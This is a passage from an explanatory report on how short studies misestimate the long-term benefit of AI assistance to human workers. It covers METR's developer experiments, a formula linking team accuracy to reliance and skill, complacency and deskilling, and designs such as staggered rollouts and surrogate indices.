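METR (2026) considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. If AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other seven, the true saving is 15 percent. But if the developer holds back those three tasks, the experiment will show no saving.

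METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to accept a task without AI. Some developers left such tasks unfinished, and others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long either task took. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speedup of about 20 percent after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that favor a high estimate.

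The change between the two studies can't be attributed to practice alone, since by late 2025 the developers had better tools as well as more experience, and only ten of the original 16 took part again. The experiment had also become harder to run, because the people who had come to depend most on AI were the least willing to give it up for half of their tasks.

The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this problem by giving everyone an AI. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a script for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This pilot used a single task and didn't measure how much faster either group was than people without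 AI. But it suggests that a better model can change a team's performance substantially without months of practice. A result from early 2025 may understate how much AI helps programmers today, even if it was correct at the time.

### Faster tasks and slower reviews

Time saved on a task can overstate the value gained. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its own technical staff and estimated that the coding agent Claude Code had sped up the tasks they used it on by a factor of 1.5 to 13. It calls this a soft upper bound on the real benefit. People choose to use an agent where it helps most, and they may use it for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. METR's survey of 349 technical workers (2026) gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard for their data. The AI may save days of work, but the researcher might have managed well without a dashboard.

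Delays later in the process can also offset some of the time that individual programmers save. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the companies' software output rose by less. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which a colleague checks each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. An experiment that timed only the programmer would have measured the hours saved writing code but not the extra hours colleagues spent reviewing it.

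## How do shifting reliance and skill change a complementarity estimate?

An early estimate can go out of date even when the tool, the cases and the staff stay the same, because how people use the AI's answers and how well they do the job without it both change. These changes can raise the complementarity gap, lower it, or leave it the same while people stop catching the AI's mistakes.

### A formula for team accuracy

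Suppose a person answers each question alone, then sees the AI's answer and either switches to it or keeps their own. Five numbers determine how often they end up right:

- a is the AI's accuracy.
- h1 is the accuracy of the person's first answers on cases the AI gets right.
- h0 is the accuracy of the person's first answers on cases the AI gets wrong.
- r1 is how often the person switches when the AI is right and they are wrong.
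- r0 is how often the person switches when the AI is wrong and they are right.

When the AI is right, the person can be right from the start (h1) or start out wrong and switch, which adds (1 − h1)r1. When the AI is wrong, the person has to be right from the start and refuse to switch, which gives h0(1 − r0). Weighting the two situations by how often they occur gives the team's accuracy, T:

T = a[h1 + (1 − h1)r1] + (1 − a)h0(1 − r0)

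The formula assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, and that they never reach a right answer that neither they nor the AI had at first. If there are only two possible answers, the second assumption follows from the first. The second assumption can fail on open-ended questions, where even a wrong suggestion may help someone think of the right answer.

The two switching rates come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), which calls r1 "relative AI reliance" and 1 − r0 "relative self-reliance". Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agree from the start.

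The person's accuracy alone, H, is a·h1 + (1 − a)h0. If the AI is the better of the two, the complementarity gap is T − a, which simplifies to:

gap = (1 − a)h0(1 − r0) − a(1 − h1)(1 − r1)

The team beats the AI alone only if the share of cases where the person corrects an AI error is larger than the share where they reject a right answer from the AI.

### An invented team at four stages

In this invented example, the AI is right 80 percent of the time. The person starts with h1 = 0.8 and h0 = 0.6, so when working alone they are right 76 percent of the time.

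| Stage | Person alone | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers rejected | Team | Gap | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First session (r1 = 0.5, r0 = 0.3) | 760 | 84 | 80 | 804 | +4 | +44 |
| After learning when to rely (0.8, 0.2) | 760 | 96 | 32 | 864 | +64 | +104 |
| After complacency (0.95, 0.9) | 760 | 12 | 8 | 804 | +4 | +44 |
| After complacency and skill loss (0.95, 0.9) | 640 | 8 | 12 | 796 | −4 | +156 |

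*Invented numbers, per 1,000 cases. The AI alone gets 800 right. In the last row, h1 has fallen to 0.7 and h0 to 0.4.*

If the person learns when to rely on the AI, the gap grows from 0.4 to 6.4 percentage points, and a one-session study would have missed nearly all of that growth. If they become complacent and lose skill, the gap turns slightly negative, and the same study would have overestimated the long-term gap.

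With complacency alone, the gap doesn't change. The person corrects far fewer of the AI's errors than in the first session, 12 of 200 instead of 84, but also rejects far fewer of its right answers, and the two effects cancel exactly. A researcher who measured only accuracy, at the start and a year later, would miss this change, which matters a great deal if those errors are the dangerous ones.

It also matters if the AI gets worse. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and the AI's accuracy on its images drops to 60 percent. The doctors are still right 76 percent of the time alone and switch as often as before. The first-session team would then be right 73.6 percent of the time and the complacent team 62.2 percent. (This assumes that the doctors do as well on the AI's new errors as on the other cases it used to get right.)

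Skill loss lowers this team's accuracy by less than a point, because someone who copies nearly every answer makes little use of their own skill. The loss has a larger effect when the employer tries to undo the complacency. If the person went back to the switching rates in the second row, the team would reach 81.6 percent instead of 86.4, because the person would now have fewer right answers of their own to keep.

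### Accepting more advice without choosing better

Someone who can't tell good advice from bad will switch equally often in both situations. If r1 and r0 both equal r, the formula reduces to:

T = H + r(a − H)

The team's accuracy then always lies between the person's and the AI's, so complementarity is impossible however much advice the person takes. Accepting more advice moves the team's accuracy towards the AI's, which helps if the AI is better than the person and hurts if it is worse.

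Schemmer and colleagues' experiment comes close to this situation. Its 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, using 16 reviews chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. Participants who saw no explanations switched to right advice 30 percent of the time and to wrong advice 28 percent of the time. They were right 55.5 percent of the time on their own, so the formula gives about 54 percent for the team. The team's measured accuracy was 53.9 percent.

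People in this group rejected 72 percent of wrong advice, but they also rejected 70 percent of right advice. Their high self-reliance is therefore weak evidence that they could recognise wrong advice, though Schemmer and colleagues interpret it that way. Participants who saw the words behind the AI's verdict switched to right advice 39 percent of the time and to wrong advice 31 percent of the time, which suggests they were somewhat better at telling the two apart.

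The direction of the error in short studies therefore depends partly on who is better at the task. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams in which the AI was better than the person tended to perform well below the AI alone. If the people in those teams accepted more advice over the following months, the gap would shrink towards zero and the early estimate would be too pessimistic, even if they had learned nothing about when the AI is wrong. In teams where the person is better, the same drift would make the early estimate too optimistic.

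Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues show that a team's accuracy is a poor measure of how much the person relies on the AI. If the AI is right on 70 percent of two-way choices, the team can also score 70 percent when the person follows anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of its recommendations. A person who follows 40 percent corrects all of the AI's errors but rejects an equal number of its right answers, while a person who follows every recommendation may not be reading the cases.

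### When the comparison itself moves

Augmentation can be even more misleading than the gap. It rises from 4.4 to 15.6 points between the first and last rows of the invented example, even though the team gets slightly worse. The AI seems to help more because the person has become much worse at working without it.

Heydari expresses the problem as a general identity, which holds for any benchmark:

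change in gap = change in team score − change in benchmark score

The gap between a team's score and its benchmark grows if the benchmark falls faster than the team's score. In Heydari's example, the team's score falls from 90 to 85 while the person's unaided score falls from 80 to 70, so augmentation, the team's gain over the person alone, rises from 10 to 15. The complementarity gap compares the team with either the person or the AI alone, whichever scores higher. If the AI scores 75 throughout, this benchmark can't fall below 75, so it drops from 80 to 75 and the gap stays at 10, even though the team's score has fallen by five points.

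A company that tests its staff every year with and without AI could therefore report growing benefits from a tool that is making them worse at their jobs. Something similar may have happened with the Polish endoscopists, whose unaided detection rate fell after they started using AI.

Comparing the team with people who have never used AI avoids this mistake. If they stay at 76 percent in the invented example, the long-run benefit after complacency and skill loss is 3.6 points, not 15.6. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, the 3.6 points are the sum of an immediate effect of 4.4 points and a habituation effect of −0.8.

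#### A benchmark that rose

Practice can also raise the benchmark. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini. The study's AI fact-checker was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, but on only 60.5 percent of the 280 where it was least confident. On those 280, people working alone scored 67.3 percent, and people who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, scored 73.3 percent.

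Jain and colleagues later repeated the test with the same pool of workers, who had by then done more fact-checking. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1 percent, and showing people the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. People who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and its confidence, scored 70.0 percent, significantly worse than people working alone. Someone relying only on the earlier test would have recommended a display that no longer helped significantly in the later one.

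The AI's accuracy hadn't changed, so the difference came from the workers, though not necessarily from practice. Jain and colleagues didn't follow individual workers, and less capable ones may have dropped out of the pool.

Complementarity persisted even though the assistance had stopped helping. When the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of unaided people decided the rest, the combination scored 89.3 percent in the first round and 90.3 percent in the last, both higher than the AI alone.

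### One moment or a whole history

Measuring every score on the same day still leaves out how the team's skills and habits developed. Heydari therefore separates comparisons at one moment from comparisons of whole histories. A comparison at one moment takes people's current skills and habits as given and tests whether the team beats the person, the AI or some other way of working. A comparison of histories starts each way of working from the same point and follows the skills and habits that develop under it. The researcher adds up performance over the whole period, perhaps giving later results less weight, and subtracts the cost of any changes to the arrangement.

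Single-day and long-term comparisons can favour opposite decisions. Suppose the invented team has learned when to rely on the AI, and its employer makes people work without it one day in five. They score 76 percent on those days and 86.4 percent on the others, for an average of 84.3. A single-day comparison favours dropping the practice days, which would at first raise the average by about two points. But if practice prevents complacency and skill loss, dropping it would eventually lower the team's score to 79.6 percent, almost five points below the average with practice days. The example assumes that practice days work this well, which no single-day comparison could test.

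A person's history also affects which cases they can solve, even if their overall accuracy is the same. Heydari illustrates this with a mathematical model of 25 types of case, where the AI always solves 20 and never solves the other five. Two people train until each can solve 17 types, or 68 percent.

| How the person trained | Types known among the AI's 20 | Types known among the AI's 5 failures |
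|---|---|---|
| Using the AI's answers | 16 | 1 |
| Attempting each case first | 14.3 | 2.7 |

*Averages from Heydari's model.*

In the formula, h0 is 0.2 for the first person and 0.54 for the second. In this model, using the AI's answer alone is better than having the first person attempt new cases, but having the second person attempt them is worth the effort.

This result assumes that people learn nothing about the AI's blind spots while they follow its answers. If they learned as much about those blind spots whether or not they followed its answers, the two kinds of training would produce the same knowledge. A person who follows the AI's answers but regularly hears how its mistakes turned out might well learn something about its blind spots.

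### What a better AI does to the same team

New models also raise the benchmark. The next table shows the invented team after the supplier improves the AI's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent, while the person's own accuracy and switching rates stay the same.

| Stage | Team with the 80% AI | Gap | Team with the 90% AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 80.4% | +0.4 | 84.2% | −5.8 |
| After learning when to rely | 86.4% | +6.4 | 90.8% | +0.8 |
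| After complacency | 80.4% | +0.4 | 89.6% | −0.4 |
| After complacency and skill loss | 79.6% | −0.4 | 88.9% | −1.1 |

*Invented numbers, with gaps in percentage points. The person does as well on the errors that the new AI fixes as on those it still makes.*

All four teams become more accurate, and all four gaps shrink. The first-session team gains the least because the person still rejects half of the AI's correct answers that contradict their own. The complacent team gets nearly the full benefit of the upgrade and now beats the first-session team by more than five points. If the AI had got worse, it would have lost by 11. The harm from complacency therefore depends on whether the AI's accuracy later rises or falls.

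Upgrading the AI during a study can also hide learning. If a researcher measures the first session with the old model and the later stage with the new one, the gap goes from 0.4 to 0.8 points. The estimate barely changes even though the person has become much better at using the AI.

Habits that suited the old model may even rule out complementarity with the new one. Schoeffer and colleagues show that, for choices between two options, a team can beat an AI with accuracy a only if the person follows more than 2a − 1 of its recommendations. That threshold is 40 percent for an AI that is 70 percent accurate and 80 percent for one that is 90 percent accurate. Someone who overrides 25 recommendations in 100 could therefore beat the weaker AI. With the stronger one, at most 10 of those 25 recommendations can be wrong, so at least 15 overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one.

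Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a different model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They assume that people treat the AI's recommendation as independent evidence even when it rests partly on facts they already know. A doctor might count the same blood test twice, once from the chart and once through the AI. Under this assumption, if AI keeps improving while people keep using it the same way, the AI alone eventually outperforms the team.

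Learning to use the AI better delays the point at which the AI alone catches up with the team. In the invented example, the AI catches up with the first-session team at about 81 percent accuracy, and with the team that has learned when to rely on it at about 91 percent. Both calculations assume that people's behaviour stays the same as the AI improves, which may not be true of real users.

### Which of these numbers do researchers measure?

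Researchers often measure the team's accuracy and the person's, but most of the recent effect sizes that Vaccaro and colleagues collected lack the AI's own score. The colonoscopy studies followed unaided performance over months but didn't split it into h1 and h0. The records from Zara and the customer support company cover long periods and include how often people followed the AI's advice, but not how often that advice was right.

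Most measurements of r1 and r0 come from single sessions. Schemmer and colleagues measured both, as did Jones and colleagues, who looked at people's first disagreements with a language model. Many studies don't report both. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures, the weight of advice and the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to the AI's.

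The switch fraction combines r1 and r0. In the invented example, the person switches in 41 percent of disagreements in the first session, 54 percent after learning when to rely on the AI, and 93 percent after becoming complacent. A rise from 41 to 54 percent could therefore be good or bad. If the person switched in a random 54 percent of disagreements, the team's accuracy would be only 78.2 percent, compared with 86.4 percent when the person has learned when to switch.

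Even when researchers record all three answers (the person's first, the AI's and the final one), they disagree on how to score them. Raees and Papangelis describe three competing schemes. If the person's first answer and the AI's answer are both wrong but the final answer is right, one scheme counts this as appropriate reliance, another counts it as beneficial underreliance, and the third leaves it out.

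The largest gap in the evidence is how h0 and r0 change over months, since these determine whether people still catch the AI's errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that people's errors were more similar to the model's when they had assistance. People may have given up right answers (a high r0), or they may never have had them (a low h0). An employer would need to know which, because a high r0 calls for better checking and a low h0 calls for more practice.

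Without a first answer, the two are hard to separate. Jain and colleagues didn't ask for one, but they split accuracy by whether the AI was right. Where it was right, people given the search results and quotations scored 79.3 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for a separate group working alone. Where it was wrong, the scores were 64.0 and 61.5 percent. This small gain could be chance. If it is real, the formula's assumption is false, because the AI would have helped people find right answers even where its own was wrong.

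Asking for a first answer has its own drawback, because it is also a form of cognitive forcing. A doctor who sees the AI's answer as soon as she opens a scan may accept its errors more often than she would in an experiment that made her answer first.

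## Which study designs can reveal long-term effects, and when is one session enough?

Researchers can sometimes measure how reliance and skill change without a year-long study across dozens of workplaces. Some of the most useful additions to a short experiment cost almost nothing. Expensive designs mostly add a better comparison, such as with people who never had the AI or have only just received it.

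### Getting more from the same participants

The easiest improvement is to start with practice trials and then report results by block, such as the first, middle and last ten trials. With 200 participants, accuracy over ten trials each has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The blocks are comparable only if later cases are no harder than earlier ones, which researchers can ensure by shuffling the order for each participant.

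Berger and colleagues found trial-level data for three of the studies they examined. Participants moved towards a better-performing AI over the trials only when they had informative signals to learn from. Berger and colleagues ask researchers to publish such data so that a meta-analysis can pool the later trials, after people have had a chance to learn. Even with such data, researchers need a comparison group without AI to rule out tiredness as the cause of a decline. Practice trials remove people's first reactions from the results, so studies of first reactions shouldn't use them.

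Bringing the same people back for several sessions shows how they change over days or weeks. Each person serves as their own comparison, so it matters less that some are better at the task than others. Researchers have to assume that nothing else changed between sessions and that the people who return resemble those who don't. Two measurements are rarely enough, because they can't show whether a change is levelling off or whether one of them was unusual.

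A study labeled longitudinal may not meet even these conditions. *Longitudinal Studies in HCI Research* covers 106 papers presented between 1982 and 2019 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Sixteen of the studies lasted two weeks or less, 25 lasted a year or longer, and 22 had no clear duration. About a third of the papers didn't discuss whether anything had changed or stayed stable. One five-year study consisted of surveys at the beginning and end. By contrast, a study of typing by eye movement had only ten 15-minute sessions but showed that learning slowed markedly after the fourth.

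Periodic unaided tests add information about skill. For example, participants might do a set of cases without the AI every month, which gives their current unaided baseline as long as they try as hard as they do at work. Heydari points out that such tests also give people practice, so a monthly test could prevent the decline it is meant to detect. One way to check for this is to randomly vary how often people take the test. If those tested every month do better at the end than those tested only once, the testing itself has probably helped them.

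### Adding people who don't have the AI

None of these designs shows how people would have done over the same months without the AI. A control group that never gets the AI can show this if researchers assign people at random and keep measuring both groups. Researchers also have to decide whether to compare the groups after the same amount of time or the same number of cases. If the AI lets people handle twice as many cases, a comparison after three months includes the effect of the extra experience, while a comparison after each person has handled 1,000 cases leaves it out.

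A control group fails if people refuse to be in it, as METR found with programmers. METR has considered paying more for a shorter, more intensive experiment, or setting the tasks itself so that developers can't hold any back. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. That would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the AI, but it would discourage even more of them from taking part and make the estimate less precise.

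In a staggered introduction, every site gets the AI, but on different dates. Sites still waiting serve as the comparison for those that have started, just as the customer support agents without the tool did for their colleagues. The design assumes that all the sites would have changed in the same way without the AI, which is doubtful if the most eager hospital volunteers to go first. Randomizing the order helps, but with only six hospitals, researchers could still mistake the effect of a new manager at one of them for an effect of the AI. Once the last site has started, there are no sites without the AI left to compare against.

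The most disruptive design takes the AI away at random from people who are used to it. Comparing them with colleagues who keep it shows how much the AI currently adds to their work. It doesn't show whether they have lost skill, because both groups have the same history of using it. To measure skill loss, Heydari recommends randomising who uses the AI from the start and later putting everyone under the same rules. If former users then do worse without the AI than people who never had it, the difference comes from their earlier use. The test has to last long enough for people to readjust to working without the AI.

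### How online experiments separate novelty from learning

Internet companies face a similar problem whenever they change a website. In an experiment described in *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), Microsoft replaced the webmail link on the MSN homepage with a button that opened a mail app. The button got 28 percent more clicks than the old link, but the difference shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues think users were clicking in confusion, expecting their webmail, until they learned of the change.

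*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google studied whether people learn to ignore search advertisements. Google compared two groups who were seeing the same version on the same day. One had seen it for weeks or months, and the other had only just started, so any difference between them had to come from what they had seen before. Tracking the difference between the old and new versions over time isn't a reliable way to detect such learning, because seasons and other updates can change how well a new version works even if its users haven't changed.

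Google made this comparison in two ways. In the first, it ran the old and new versions side by side for a long time and then gave everyone the same one. This works well but gives no answer until the end. In the second, it took a large pool of users who normally saw the old version, showed the new one to a fresh random sample of them each day, and compared that day's sample with long-term users of the new version. In ten such studies, people's willingness to click on advertisements moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Partly because of these long-term studies, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile pages by about half over two years.

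### A schedule for an AI adviser

The same method can separate first reactions to an AI adviser from lasting changes. Suppose an insurance company randomly divides its claims handlers into four groups that start using the AI at different times. Every group gets a random selection of the same week's claims.

| Group | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 13 | Week 14, nobody has the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never has the AI | 70% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
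| AI from week 1 | 76% | 80% | 77% | 69% |
| AI from week 5 | 70% | 77% | 80% | 71% |
| AI from week 13 | 70% | 71% | 79% | 73% |

*Invented shares of claims decided correctly.*

People using the AI for the first time do 6 points better than those without it, whichever week they start. In week 5, the handlers who have had the AI for a month do 3 points better than that week's newcomers, so they have learned to use it better. By week 13, these same handlers do 2 points worse than that week's newcomers. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, the immediate effect is still 6 in week 13, but the habituation effect has gone from +3 to −2, so the total benefit is 4.

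Accuracy rises from 76 to 77 percent in the group that started using the AI in week 1, but it rises 3 points in the group without AI, so either everyone has become better at the work or the claims have become easier. A researcher who followed only the first group would see its small gain and conclude that all was well. In week 14, the people who have used the AI longest score 4 points lower than those who never had it, which is evidence of lost skill if the difference persists.

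If the AI alone got 78 percent of the same claims right every week, the complementarity gap for the first group to use it would go from −2 to +2 and then to −1. A study that stopped in week 5 would have reported complementarity that had disappeared two months later.

Sadeghi and colleagues propose a cheaper version that needs only the first two groups:

habituation effect = change in the AI group − change in the group without AI

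The change from week 1 to week 13 is 1 − 3 = −2, the same answer as before. If a person's scores in different weeks have a correlation of 0.5, the two-group design needs about half as many people as the four-group schedule for the same precision. However, it assumes that newcomers would gain as much in week 13 as they did in week 1. Suppose the supplier improves the AI in week 12, and everyone who has it scores 2 points higher in week 13. The two-group calculation would then give zero and hide the decline, while the comparison with newcomers would still give −2.

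Either version needs many people. If handlers' scores had a standard deviation of 11 points, as in the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, the four-group schedule would need about 470 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point habituation effect. Someone who has used an AI adviser for a week is no longer new to it, so the study must keep recruiting newcomers. Google could draw them from an enormous pool, but a hospital with 40 radiologists would soon run out and have to join with other hospitals.

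### Can early trust predict later performance?

Researchers who can't wait a year sometimes use a surrogate, an early outcome that stands in for a later one. Cancer trials may use the size of a tumour as a surrogate for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early outcomes into one prediction. In the simplest case, with two early outcomes, the calculation is:

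predicted long-term effect = (effect on outcome 1 × weight 1) + (effect on outcome 2 × weight 2)

The experiment provides the effects, and the weights come from other data in which researchers can see how the early outcomes relate to the later one.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from Riverside's early results and data from three other sites. Their prediction used employment, earnings and benefit records from the first six quarters, and it came close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years.

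The method requires a fair comparison between the groups in the experiment, usually through random assignment. The treatment must also affect the later outcome only through the early outcomes, and the early outcomes must predict the later one in the same way in both datasets. Early trust in an AI is unlikely to meet the last two conditions. Using an AI can reduce someone's unaided skill without changing how much they trust it, so the long-term effect doesn't all pass through trust. Trust can also predict good performance in one dataset and bad performance in the other if the AI is accurate in only one of them.

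Suppose that in a company's records, each extra point of trust in an AI goes with 3 more points of accuracy a year later, because staff came to trust the AI where it was often right. A designer then makes the AI sound more confident, and trust rises by a point. The surrogate method predicts a 3-point gain in accuracy, but the AI's advice is no better and people may now check it less, so accuracy could fall. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls this kind of failure, in which an early gain goes with a later loss, the surrogate paradox. The virtual spacecraft teams came close to it. Participants rated their supposed AI teammate more highly over three sessions, while their teams did worse than the all-human ones.

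An early measurement of the outcome itself is usually a better choice. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts from 15 online platforms broadly agreed that more elaborate surrogates often do no better. For a human-AI team, that would mean using accuracy in the last block of trials, with the AI's errors counted separately, rather than a trust questionnaire. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogates that have correctly predicted long-term results in several studies. To build one, human-AI researchers would first need more long studies that record both early and late outcomes.

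### What goes wrong in practice

Researchers should keep testing people who stop using the AI and count them in their original group. Suppose 80 of 100 people keep using the AI and get 80 percent of cases right, while the 20 who stop get 65 percent. The group's average is 77 percent, and leaving out the 20 who stopped would overstate it by three points.

**Changing versions.** *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the AI's version for the length of a study. In a workplace, that may be impossible or may leave staff with an outdated tool. Researchers can then test each version on its own, using the same set of cases, and include newcomers after each major update. If newcomers do better than experienced users, part of the reason may be that they have no habits from the old version to unlearn.

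In a short study of an accurate AI, people see hardly any mistakes, so researchers may have to plant some. Planting one error for each of 200 people would show how often people miss them, to within about 7 percentage points. But if someone sees 100 outputs a month from an AI that is 99 percent accurate, one planted error a month doubles the error rate they experience and may make them more careful. It is therefore better to spread planted errors across many people, so that each person sees only a few.

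**Contamination** happens when people in the control group use a chatbot on their own or pick up methods from colleagues who have the AI. If 30 percent of them use a tool that adds 6 points, the measured benefit shrinks to 4.2 points. Researchers can ask about outside use and assign whole offices instead of individuals. Assigning whole offices makes the study less precise, because people in the same office tend to resemble each other. With 20 offices of 20 people, and 5 percent of the variation in scores lying between offices, 400 people provide about as much information as 205 people assigned individually.

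A control group that works without the AI is easier to justify before there is good evidence that the AI helps. Staggered introduction is often the fairest compromise, since few organisations can train everyone at once and a random order favours nobody. Taking a useful AI away, or planting errors, could harm patients or customers. Researchers can avoid most of that risk by using old cases with known outcomes, though people may be more alert in a test than on an ordinary working day.

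### When is one session enough?

One session is enough when people are likely to use a tool for a given purpose only once. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a letter about an inheritance, for example, may never need it for that purpose again. A study of first-time users reflects how such people use the tool, and giving participants ten practice sessions would make the study less realistic.

Short experiments are also good at isolating causes. Researchers can keep the AI fixed, assign people at random, retain almost every participant, and test several versions for the cost of one long study. Jones and colleagues needed less than an hour per person to show that feedback determines whether an adviser's record matters, which would be hard to establish from a year of office records. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, a short study can estimate the immediate effect well, and any long-run estimate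 also requires that effect.

Online experiments give some support for trusting early results. The experts at the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues largely agreed that effects rarely change direction between the short and the long run. In 95 percent of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. The size of an effect is less stable than its direction. A feature at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7 percent at first but by only 2.5 percent later. Some effects of extra advertising on the music service Pandora more than doubled between two months and a year.

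This evidence applies only partly to human-AI teams. Two weeks of normal use is much longer than one laboratory session, and a launch decision can stay the same even if the benefit halves. Companies also tend to stop experiments with very large effects early, so their long experiments aren't a fair sample. Many of the exceptions involve quality, which is a further reason for caution. When Facebook switched off filters against clickbait and similar content for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. An AI that writes fluent but unreliable answers could likewise be popular at first and then disappoint its users once they find enough mistakes.

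Designers often need only to know which of two interfaces is better, and a short study can tell them that even if it gets both scores wrong:

later difference = early difference + (change in A − change in B)

The ranking of two interfaces in a first session holds as long as later changes affect both about equally. Suppose interface A scores 80 and B scores 76 in the first session. If both lose 5 points over the next six months, A is still ahead by 4. If A loses 8 points and B loses 2, B ends up ahead by 2.

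Unequal changes are likely when one design takes longer to learn than the other. *Longitudinal Studies in HCI Research* describes a comparison of a laser pointer with a mouse, in which a single session would have exaggerated the mouse's advantage because people had not yet practised with the laser pointer. In another study, people's preferences between two mobile apps shifted over four months of use and ended up completely different from those at the start. With AI advisers, the early ranking is doubtful if one version gives answers while the other makes people think first. The answers may save time on the first day but reduce people's skill over a year, while the prompts to think may lose their effect. A single session is safer for comparing two versions that differ only in how they lay out the same advice.

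### A checklist for authors and readers

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks each study to state which people, tasks, settings and AI its findings apply to. For human-AI teams, the stage of use belongs on that list as well. A reader should be able to find the following in a paper:

- how much experience participants had with this AI, with similar tools and with the task itself
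- the number of sessions, the cases in each and the time between them
- results by trial block or by week, not only as one average
- scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the team, on comparable cases from the same period
- the AI's version, and its score after every update
- how many AI errors each participant saw, and how many they caught early and late in the study
- whether participants found out the right answers, and how soon
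- who dropped out of each group, and how they had been doing before they left
- whether the control group used other AI tools, and how the researchers checked
- whether the conclusion is about first use, a period of adjustment or a steady state, and, for a steady state, at least three measurements that show results levelling off
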